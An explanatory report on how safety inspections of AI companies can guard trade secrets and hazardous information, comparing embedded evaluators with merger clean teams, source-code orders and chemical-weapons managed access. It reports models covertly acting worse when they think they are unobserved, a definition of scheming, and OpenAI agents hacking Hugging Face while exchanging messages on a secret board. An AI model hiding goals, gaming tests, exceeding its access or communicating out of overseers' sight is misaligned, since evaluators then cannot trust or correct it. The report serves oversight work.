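# Protecting trade secrets and dangerous capabilities during safety inspections of AI companies

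## What an inspection has to see and what it can leak

In a safety inspection of an AI company, outsiders examine how the company trains, tests, guards and uses its models. The inspectors have to see things that the company keeps from the public. Some of that material would help a competitor, and some would help someone who meant to do serious harm, so an inspection needs rules on who may see what, and what they may take away or publish. Merger lawyers, arms inspectors and cryptographers have worked on versions of this problem for decades, and the AI industry began serious work on it in September 2026.

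On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Such embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems and staff. They would check that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes seat supervisors among a bank's employees. According to Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, the evaluators would get desks and access badges, and could publish their key findings without editorial control from Anthropic, including what access they had not received. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that their access would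 match that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day.

The industry then came close to promising outside audits. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord created no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

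That left the terms of access to negotiation, which quickly turned to trade secrets. Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported on 13 October in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that evaluators working on site would take proprietary information to rivals. The proposals under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

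According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports.

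### Trade secrets and hazards

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. European Union law has much the same test. An owner who shows the information to someone with no duty of confidence can lose the protection altogether, so a company has a legal as well as a commercial reason to make an inspector sign a non-disclosure agreement first.

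Much of what an AI company knows fits the definition. Its most valuable possession is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It also guards its training methods, its training data, how many chips it has and how it uses them, and its unreleased results. Failed experiments count too, because a competitor who learns of them can avoid repeating them.

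Some of these secrets leak more easily than others. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes "diffuse" from "concentrated" information in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Diffuse information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk, so a company can contain it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data may leave them. Concentrated information, such as a detail of an algorithm or of a model's architecture, fits into a few sentences, and an evaluator who has understood it will still know it after the inspection.

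An inspection can also leak hazardous capability information, meaning details that would help someone cause serious harm. An inspector who tests whether a model will assist with a biological weapon may end up with whatever help the model gives. An inspector who tests a model's safeguards may end up with a prompt that defeats them. Software flaws that the maker has not patched even have a market price. An evaluator interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 apiece, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

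A leaked trade secret harms its owner mainly if a rival gets it, but leaked hazardous information matters whoever gets it, so the two need different protections. Against a rival, a company can use a contract, a claim for damages or a cooling-off period, during which the inspector may not take a job where the secrets would be useful. It can also wait until its methods are out of date. Apollo suggests trying out inspections on old training runs, where a leak would worry the developer much less. These measures do little about a leaked weapon recipe. Damages cannot undo an attack, and a ban on working for competitors does not restrain a stranger who gets the recipe. Waiting helps only with some hazards. A hole in a safeguard stops being dangerous once the company has closed it, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not expire in that way. Model weights are both a trade secret and a hazard,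 since a rival could sell the model and a criminal could strip out its safeguards.

Evaluators themselves accept that some information should not be published. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The letter would let companies redact reports for a limited time to protect a fixed list of interests, which includes intellectual property as a separate item from security and public safety.

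### What each level of access can verify

At the lowest level of access, an inspector can only put questions to a model and read its answers. This can prove that a model is able to do something, or that a safeguard fails. It is much weaker evidence that a model is harmless, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes a joint project with OpenAI that measured this effect. Researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model writes out before it answers. Removing passages in which the model wondered whether it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An inspector limited to queries could not run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the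 model's reasoning partway through.

An inspector with access to internals can read the raw reasoning, work with versions of the model that have weaker safeguards, and examine activations, the model's internal states as it produces an answer. Activations can reveal what the written reasoning leaves out. In Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, which Apollo cites, the model wrote that it might be in a test at a rate of 0.8%. Probes of its activations found unwritten signs of the same awareness at a rate of 6.5%, so an inspector with only the text would have missed most of it.

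All this concerns one finished model, and Apollo Research has argued through 2026 that testing the final checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) is not enough, however deep the test goes. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out three limitations of such testing. First, some of the gravest risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Second, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Third, models can recognise when they are being tested.

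Apollo Research's July paper on training runs adds an argument about scheming, which it defines as a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while hiding this from them. A scheming model can pass a final test only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is opaque to the people reading it. Partway through training, one of those conditions may not hold yet, so an intermediate checkpoint might show openly what the final one conceals. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in the wild. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. But the argument requires only that such a revealing stage be plausible, since an inspector who examines only the final model cannot rule it out.

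Inspectors can learn things from a company's documents that they can't learn from testing a checkpoint. For example, developers who notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning might respond by training it on nicer-looking examples. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times becomes hard to distinguish from teaching the model to hide the warning sign, and only a record of what the developers saw and changed would show how often they did it. Incident records are useful for a similar reason. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what had gone wrong, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Apollo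 believes that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught an incident of this kind, which arose much earlier in development.

Interviews with staff let an inspector check whether people followed the written procedure and ask about warnings that were never written down. This is why the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". Companies also find this kind of access the hardest to limit. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, allegedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing a Wall Street Journal report). The company spoke of a "breach of trust", and the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI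 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Whoever was right, employees who watched this happen would want to know exactly what they may tell an embedded evaluator.

How much access an inspection needs depends on the claim being checked. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests suggest no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during use inside the company, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Querying the model can only partly check the claim about tests. Checking the others requires someone to examine training data, internal logs and the monitoring system.

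### When the evidence is the secret

To check the claim about training, an inspector would read the rollouts from reinforcement learning to find out whether training rewarded the model for deceiving its graders. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts; a rollout is the record of one attempt. To interpret rollouts, as Apollo Research explains, the inspector also has to know the objective that training was optimising, settings such as batch size, and whether the developer filters out bad attempts or gives them a low score. Filtering matters because the model learns to repeat attempts that score highly but learns nothing from those that are discarded. So the inspector cannot judge the risk without learning a fair part of the training recipe, which is concentrated information of the most valuable kind.

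A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings likewise told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Two workarounds can partly limit how much training data the inspector sees. The developer can share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply. Or the inspector can send the developer grading instructions to run on the data and get back only the scores. Apollo doubts that the scores alone would be enough, because the inspector will almost certainly need to see some raw data to get the instructions right. The public still receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it, and has to trust the inspector instead of the company.

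### Three routes of leakage

In October, the companies mainly feared that inspectors would remember what they learned and take it to their next job. A company observer can stop an inspector from copying files and can note what she asks about, but can't stop her from remembering, and employees will be less candid with a colleague in the room. The proposed ban on working at two labs at once addresses the most direct case, but an evaluator could still leave one lab in June and start at another in July. To address that, the companies would need a cooling-off period. Both rules would reduce the risk of leaks by restricting movement between labs, but that would also make it harder for evaluators to share what they know. Part of Apollo's argument for outside evaluators is that they can pool scarce expertise and spread it over several developers.

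Secrets can also be stolen from an honest inspector, and each copy of a document on an evaluator's laptop gives thieves another chance. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) treat this as a matter of securing the evaluators as well as the model data, since an attacker can target either. Keeping all the work on the developer's own machines removes most of the risk to the developer, at least for bulky material, but creates one for the evaluator. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too, above all test questions, which lose their value once a developer has seen them. They call this a problem of "mutual privacy".

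The published report can also leak information, because rivals and criminals can read it. The usual safeguard is a redaction right, a contractual right for the company to remove confidential material before publication. A company can abuse this right by removing material that is merely embarrassing. One counterweight is meta-transparency, which allows the inspector to say publicly what the company withheld or refused, and how that limits the findings. OpenAI told Reuters that its reviewers can already say when it has made large cuts. Reporting on hazards requires more care, because even saying that a particular safeguard has a weakness shows attackers where to focus.

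### Rivals, independent bodies and governments

The harm from any of these leaks depends on who the inspector is. A rival company has the people best able to understand what they see. Inspection by a rival is also plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. But a rival can also use almost any trade secret immediately. Even if it learns only that an approach worked, and not the method, it can use that information to decide where to direct its own computing power. Competition law also restricts what rivals may tell each other.

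An independent body has no model of its own to improve, so any temptation to misuse a lab's secrets is indirect. Its staff may want jobs at the labs, and the organisation may have other business in the industry. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, which Stan describes as the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. The AI Evaluator Forum signatories would bar embedded evaluators from other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. That rule mainly protects the evaluator's independence, but it also gives the evaluator fewer ways to profit from a secret.

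Governments mostly do not sell AI models, so ordinary trade secrets are less directly useful to them, though an official may later join a company and a state may want its national champion to do well. Governments also bring data and expertise that companies lack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may have neither. But dangerous findings can be more useful to a government than to a rival lab. An intelligence service that found an unpatched flaw in widely used software during an inspection would have a reason to keep it open, while a rival lab would have little use for it.

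## Clean teams in merger review

When one company wants to buy a competitor, the two have to share confidential information. The buyer needs to know the target's earnings, debts and contracts to set a sensible price. After signing, both companies also have to plan how to combine their payrolls, factories and computer systems. But the deal may still fail because a regulator objects or the financing falls through, and the companies then go back to competing, each with staff who have seen the other's figures. Merger lawyers deal with this by setting up a clean team, a small, isolated group that sees the rival's confidential data and passes on only approved conclusions.

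US law treats the two companies as rivals until the deal closes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal competition statute, prohibits agreements between separate companies that restrain trade. Exchanging information does not automatically violate it, but a court may treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement on prices. The Hart–Scott–Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the government of a large merger and wait while officials review it. Lawyers call it gun-jumping when a buyer starts running the target during this wait. In a 2002 case against the software maker Computer Associates, the government objected to a merger agreement that required the target to get the buyer's approval before offering discounts above 20%.

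The US Federal Trade Commission enforces these laws alongside the Justice Department. In guidance for merging companies, FTC staff warn that illegal information sharing can harm competition much as a bad merger does, because a company that knows its rival's plans may compete less hard. While reviewing a merger between two hair-transplant businesses, the agency discovered that their chief executives had repeatedly told each other about future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. It brought a charge over these conversations but did not challenge the merger.

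### How a clean team works

The parties start with a written agreement that defines which information is sensitive, who may see it and whom those people may talk to. UnitedHealth and PacifiCare, two American health insurers that merged in 2005, signed two such agreements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described them in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2009), a lawsuit over the merger. One agreement let UnitedHealth's whole due diligence team, which examined PacifiCare for the buyer, see "confidential" material but not pass it on. The other created a "clean room" for "highly confidential" material, and only a subgroup of that team could enter it.

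Next, the companies choose the clean team's members. The FTC's guidance excludes anyone responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy, including people who plan products. K&L Gates' *FTC Offers Advice on Avoiding Violations in Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018) adds sales staff and those who select customers. The exclusions depend on a person's job because even an honest pricing manager will set prices differently after seeing a competitor's price list. Outside lawyers vet each member, including anyone who joins late, and companies hire consultants where they have no suitable staff.

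The seller then puts its documents in a separate data room, usually online. The FTC advises sellers to block downloading and e-mailing from it, and advises buyers to check that nobody has saved a file to a shared drive. PacifiCare's outside law firm read every document before UnitedHealth could see it. The FTC also asks sellers to consider whether a bidder could combine several individually harmless documents to work out something the seller had blacked out. It suggests releasing little information at the beginning, when many bidders are looking, and more detail near the end, when few remain and a clean team is in place.

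Much of the protection comes from aggregation. The seller replaces customers' names with codes and individual prices with averages, or pays an independent agent to collect the figures and do this for both sides. How much an average hides depends on what the reader already knows. If a market has two large customers and the buyer sells to one of them, an average over both reveals the other's price. The FTC therefore asks for more thorough redaction when a market has only a few well-known players, and the market for frontier AI models has only a few.

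Counsel has to review every report the clean team writes for colleagues outside it, and these reports should contain only blinded, aggregated versions of the sensitive data. According to Jones Day's *FTC Warns Parties on Information Exchanges* (2018), counsel should review these summaries with the team's members and redact them where necessary. At the end of the process, everyone who received confidential material destroys it. The FTC recommends that bidders also destroy their own analyses of the data, since a spreadsheet built from a rival's costs is about as useful as the costs themselves. It also recommends that the agreement set penalties for a breach and that someone check whether people followed the instructions.

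Clean team members still remember the information after the files are destroyed. The FTC's guidance does not address this, but companies often write a cooling-off period into the contract. If the deal fails, a clean team member cannot take a job in pricing, sales or product planning for the competing business until the information is out of date. Periods of six months to two years are common. OpenAI has borrowed the idea for its embedded evaluators. In the UnitedHealth deal, an actuary working for UnitedHealth applied a version of it to himself. He met PacifiCare's people to compare the two companies' planned bids for a new Medicare drug programme and wrote a summary of the risks. According to Judge Tinder (2011), in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.*, he then disqualified himself from further work on the programme.

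### Omnicare and the gun-jumping fines

That deal led to the best-known US ruling on clean teams. Omnicare, the largest American pharmacy company serving nursing homes, was negotiating with both insurers while they discussed their merger. UnitedHealth agreed to pay it the average wholesale price of each drug minus 12%, plus a dispensing fee. During due diligence, PacifiCare disclosed in answer to UnitedHealth's written questions that it expected to pay pharmacies 16% below the wholesale price. In December 2005 Omnicare signed a contract with PacifiCare at that lower rate. Soon after the merger closed, UnitedHealth dropped its own contract and joined PacifiCare's. Omnicare sued, alleging that the insurers had conspired to reduce what they paid it.

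Omnicare lost in the district court in 2009 and again on appeal in 2011, both times without a trial. Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeals releases Omnicare decision upholding pretransaction information exchange* (2011) explains that strict limits on what merging companies may exchange would discourage honest mergers, while having no limits would let competitors fix prices under cover of sham merger talks, and the appeal judges had to avoid both. According to Paul Weiss' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of "Buyers' Cartel" Claim* (2011), the insurers won because they had exchanged high-level summaries, had a legitimate purpose, and had outside lawyers supervising them.

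The insurers won even though they had followed their procedure loosely. The district court noted some failures to comply with the confidentiality agreements, and the actuary does not seem to have been a formal member of the due diligence team. He wrote his summary in a hurry so that lawyers could remove anything sensitive, but the court found no record that they ever saw it. The 16% average that PacifiCare disclosed in June was also exactly the discount that Omnicare accepted in December, so an average can be quite informative. *Omnicare* is therefore good evidence that a court will accept a clean team as a sign of honest intentions, but much weaker evidence that clean teams prevent leaks.

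Most of the cases in which companies paid penalties concern a buyer taking control before the review ended. Flakeboard, a maker of wood panels, agreed in January 2014 to buy three mills from its competitor SierraPine. While the government was still reviewing the deal, the companies closed one of the mills, in Springfield, Oregon, and steered its customers to Flakeboard. They later abandoned the purchase, but the mill stayed shut. According to the Justice Department, the companies paid a combined $3.8 million in civil penalties, and Flakeboard gave up $1.15 million in profit from the customers it had gained. The maximum penalty was then $16,000 a day for each company, or about $3.5 million apiece for a violation that lasted more than seven months. The department reduced the penalty because the companies had volunteered the evidence.

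The European Commission's case against Altice, a telecoms group, included an exchange of information. Altice's agreement to buy PT Portugal let it veto some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions before the Commission had cleared the deal. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *The European Commission fines Altice €124.5 million for "gun-jumping"* (2018) reports that Altice then gave instructions on a marketing campaign and received commercially sensitive information, among other things. The Commission imposed two fines of €62.25 million, one for failing to notify the deal in time and one for acting before clearance. The EU's General Court cut the total by €6.22 million in 2021, partly because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing, according to Slaughter and May's *Altice loses appeal against European Commission gun-jumping fine*. The Court of Justice cut it by another €3.1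 million in 2023, leaving about €115 million, according to White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A*.

The largest American penalty is far smaller, at $5.68 million. In 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy its competitor EP Energy for $1.4 billion. Oil & Gas Journal's *US FTC slaps fine on oil producers for gun-jumping deal* describes the FTC's complaint, which says EP almost immediately let Verdun and its sister company XCL take over significant parts of its daily business. A&O Shearman's *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty* notes that the investigation also covered access to competitively sensitive information. The companies settled in January 2025 for about 0.4% of the deal's value. Gibson Dunn (2025) reports that the buyers paid half and EP the other half. A company that shares its secrets too early can therefore be liable along with the one that receives them. The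 settlement also requires the companies to use clean-team agreements in future deals with competitors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty From 2021 Deal*.

None of these companies paid because a clean team member remembered something and used it. This may mean that clean teams work, or that nobody can tell when they fail, since a price set with a rival's costs in mind looks like any other price.

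### Source code in lawsuits between rivals

Clean teams in mergers mostly handle prices and contracts. Courts have had to protect source code, which is closer to what an AI inspector sees. When a software company sues a competitor for infringing a patent or stealing a trade secret, it usually has to read the competitor's code to prove its case. The code may be the defendant's most valuable asset, and a summary would not be enough because the dispute may depend on a few lines.

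The federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes much of Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases. The owner loads the code onto a secured computer in a locked room, with no connection to the internet or any other machine. The other side's lawyers and experts search the code in that room and may not copy any of it to a device. They may ask for paper copies of limited portions needed for a court filing or an expert's report, but not to read at leisure. They keep a log of everyone who has looked at the code, and lock the printed pages away. The owner may watch the whole visit, but only to make sure nobody records or copies anything.

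Under the model order, an expert can't be someone who has worked, works or expects to work for either party or a party's competitor. The side hiring an expert must first disclose the person's employment and recent clients. The owner of the code can object. If the parties can't agree, a judge decides, and the owner has to show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that expert.

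The model order uses a patent prosecution bar to limit how people can use what they remember. Anyone who has read the secret technical material may not help to write or amend patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. Without the bar, a lawyer who knew how a competitor's product worked could word a new patent to cover it, perhaps without meaning to. American courts have long accepted that even well-meaning people find it very hard to set aside what they have learned, so the bar does not depend on any suspicion of dishonesty. The expert can still work, testify and consult in the field, and gives up only the activity in which using the secret would do the most damage.

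### Applying the rules to an AI inspection

A merger team can often work from summaries. UnitedHealth's head of corporate development testified that he wanted to be sure PacifiCare's drug plan would not lose a lot of money, and that he did not need to see the nursing-home contracts for that. He could answer that question with an average. An AI inspector who reads training records can't rely on averages, because an average score over a million attempts could hide the few hundred that matter.

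Members of a clean team see raw data, and only the people who read their reports are limited to summaries. An AI inspection could work the same way, with a few inspectors reading the training records on the company's machines and everyone else getting only their conclusions. The clean team's isolated computer and printing limits would carry over almost unchanged. The main difficulty is that nobody could check the inspectors' conclusions later, because the company's secrets would stay secret after the inspection. When a merger closes, by contrast, the buyer owns the files and soon finds out whether its clean team judged them correctly.

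The lawyer's check on outgoing reports would also work differently. In a merger, counsel for both sides want the deal to survive review and fear a penalty if too much sensitive information gets through, so they have little reason to delete a finding just because it is unwelcome. An AI company's lawyer reviewing a safety report would have such a reason. The company could still have the right to redact, but someone else would have to decide whether each cut protects a real secret. In a lawsuit, a judge decides this and can also overrule a company's objection to an expert. Nobody has that power in the voluntary inspections that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.

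Clean teams would be harder to staff for AI inspections than for mergers. Many people can analyse contracts and costs, so a merging insurer or wood-panel maker can hire an accounting firm from outside its industry. The knowledge needed to judge a frontier training run is found mostly inside the few companies that carry them out. Applied to AI, the membership rule of a merger clean team would exclude anyone who chooses training methods or decides how a lab uses its computing power. The source-code rule is stricter because it also excludes past employees of a competitor, and many of the people who could understand the records once worked at a lab. An inspection body would probably have to accept former lab staff and rely on cooling-off periods before and after they serve.

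Those periods would be a greater burden than they are in mergers. A clean team member usually has an employer who can move her to another department for a year. An evaluator at a small non-profit who may not work for any AI company after an inspection loses most of her job options, and fewer good people will apply unless someone pays them for the wait. An embedded evaluator with ongoing access also learns new secrets until her last day, so the period can't begin before she leaves. Under a less restrictive rule modeled on the patent bar, a former inspector could join a competitor's safety team at once but would have to stay out of its decisions on how to train models. That rule would be harder to police than the patent bar, because public records show which lawyers handled a patent, while training decisions inside a private company leave no public trace.

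Lawyers designed clean-team rules with only competitors in mind, but some of them would also help protect hazardous information. Inspectors could report how often a model gave dangerous assistance without reproducing what it wrote, and destroy the transcripts afterwards. If a transcript contained a usable weapon recipe, the inspection would have to limit who read it in the first place.

### What AI rivals may tell each other

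Competition law constrains AI companies when they review each other's models or pool their inspectors' findings. In his September essay, Amodei asked for the government's help, writing that it need not join the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By then the companies were already talking. In mid-September, OpenAI's global policy chief said the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports.

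Both men could be right, because the law treats different kinds of cooperation differently. A company that lets in an independent evaluator has made no agreement with a competitor and needs no waiver. Two companies that tell each other about a way to defeat safeguards are exchanging information, but the FTC worries most about exchanges of prices, costs and strategic plans. Release dates, chip purchases and research plans are much closer to that kind of information. An agreement to develop more slowly carries the most legal risk because it directly limits competition.

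On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow AI development, largely through public statements on 12 September, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint based on those statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply. No court appears to have ruled on it yet. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their main claim does not depend on inspections or the exchange of safety findings, so a victory for them would not in itself make either illegal, though it would probably make company lawyers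 more nervous about any meeting between labs.

The companies' request for antitrust relief has so far had a cool reception in Washington. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in the Senate to legislate an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to shut out competitors. The exemption described in that article would permit a coordinated slowdown and is much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust shield at once. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

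Competition lawyers mostly think that the companies can manage without an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber had asked about the hardest case, agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that agency guidance would help. Only one expert whose answer was published was open to an exemption. Another recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and a third thought that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety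 under existing law.

The experts disagreed more over whether safety can count as a defence. Several trusted the rule of reason, the test by which courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. One objected that only benefits to competition count, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that 1978 case, an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. If that reading is right, two AI companies could not defend a joint slowdown by proving that it made the world safer. The objection is much weaker against an exchange of safety findings that leaves each company free to train and release what it likes.

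In mergers, the FTC suggests that an independent agent collect both companies' sensitive data and return only aggregated results. An evaluator who works at several AI labs could similarly tell each lab how common a failure is across the industry without naming the labs that had it. With so few labs, though, they might guess which ones did. The evaluator would also have to keep each lab's plans from the others, because competitors can break the law by coordinating through an intermediary, just as they can by talking directly.

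In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several members of the November panel recommended business review letters. To get one, a group of companies describes its plans to the Justice Department, which replies whether it currently intends to sue. A letter could cover a shared inspection programme in detail, including the clean-team rules. However, it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, and only a statute could stop suits like theirs.

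## Managed access at chemical and nuclear sites

Arms inspectors often visit hosts who would rather keep them out, whereas a clean team works between two companies that both want a deal. The building inspectors want to see may also stand on a military base that holds secrets unrelated to the treaty. Negotiators dealt with this through managed access, a set of inspection rules that let the host hide unrelated secrets if it offers another way to answer the inspector's question.

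The most detailed version of managed access is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned making, storing and using chemical weapons since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that member countries declare to it. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

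### The steps of a challenge inspection

The accusing government names the site and sets out its evidence. The OPCW's Director-General picks a small team, which can't include nationals of the accusing or host country. The OPCW sends member countries the inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications in advance so that they can object to individuals, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*. Once a host has notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. The accusing government may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report must mention the refusal.

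The treaty annex in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets a deadline for almost every step. The timetable below is for a site that the host has never declared.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
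| Within 24 hours of arrival | The host accepts the accuser's perimeter or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | The host brings the team to the perimeter |
| Within 108 hours of arrival | The host gives the team access inside |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The accuser draws the perimeter around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host may propose a wider one that encloses it. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter stands, but the host must still give access to the area the accuser requested. In the meantime, the inspectors work from outside, where they photograph and log departing traffic, check vehicles, and take air and soil samples in a band 50 metres wide. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. That exemption matters little when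 the evidence is a stock of artillery shells, but at an AI company someone could carry out a memory stick full of training records.

A host that uses every hour has about five days between learning the location and opening the first door.

Before the inspectors enter, the host may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that display data. It can restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

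The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms at random and see only those, so it doesn't know in advance which ones they will pick. If 5 rooms out of 50 contain evidence, an inspector who opens 10 has a 69% chance of finding at least one of them. If the host has put all the evidence in one room, the chance falls to 20%.

If the host covers or closes off anything, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty also forbids the host to use national security as a pretext for concealing a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they think will work, and may not seek or record unrelated information.

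The inspectors' report has to assess how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this let them do their job. The host sees a draft within 20 days and can point out any information that is confidential and unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also propose changes, which the OPCW's secretariat adopts where it can, at its own discretion. This gives the host less control than Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought over evaluators' reports this autumn. The detailed evidence goes into an appendix that stays at the OPCW.

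### Nobody has ever requested one

No country had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That does not seem to have changed since. Members have instead set up OPCW missions case by case, in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain.

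Countries have often suspected others of violating the ban on chemical weapons. The attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The United States, Israel and several Western allies believe that Iran has long had an illegal chemical weapons programme (Stricker, 2026, *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*).

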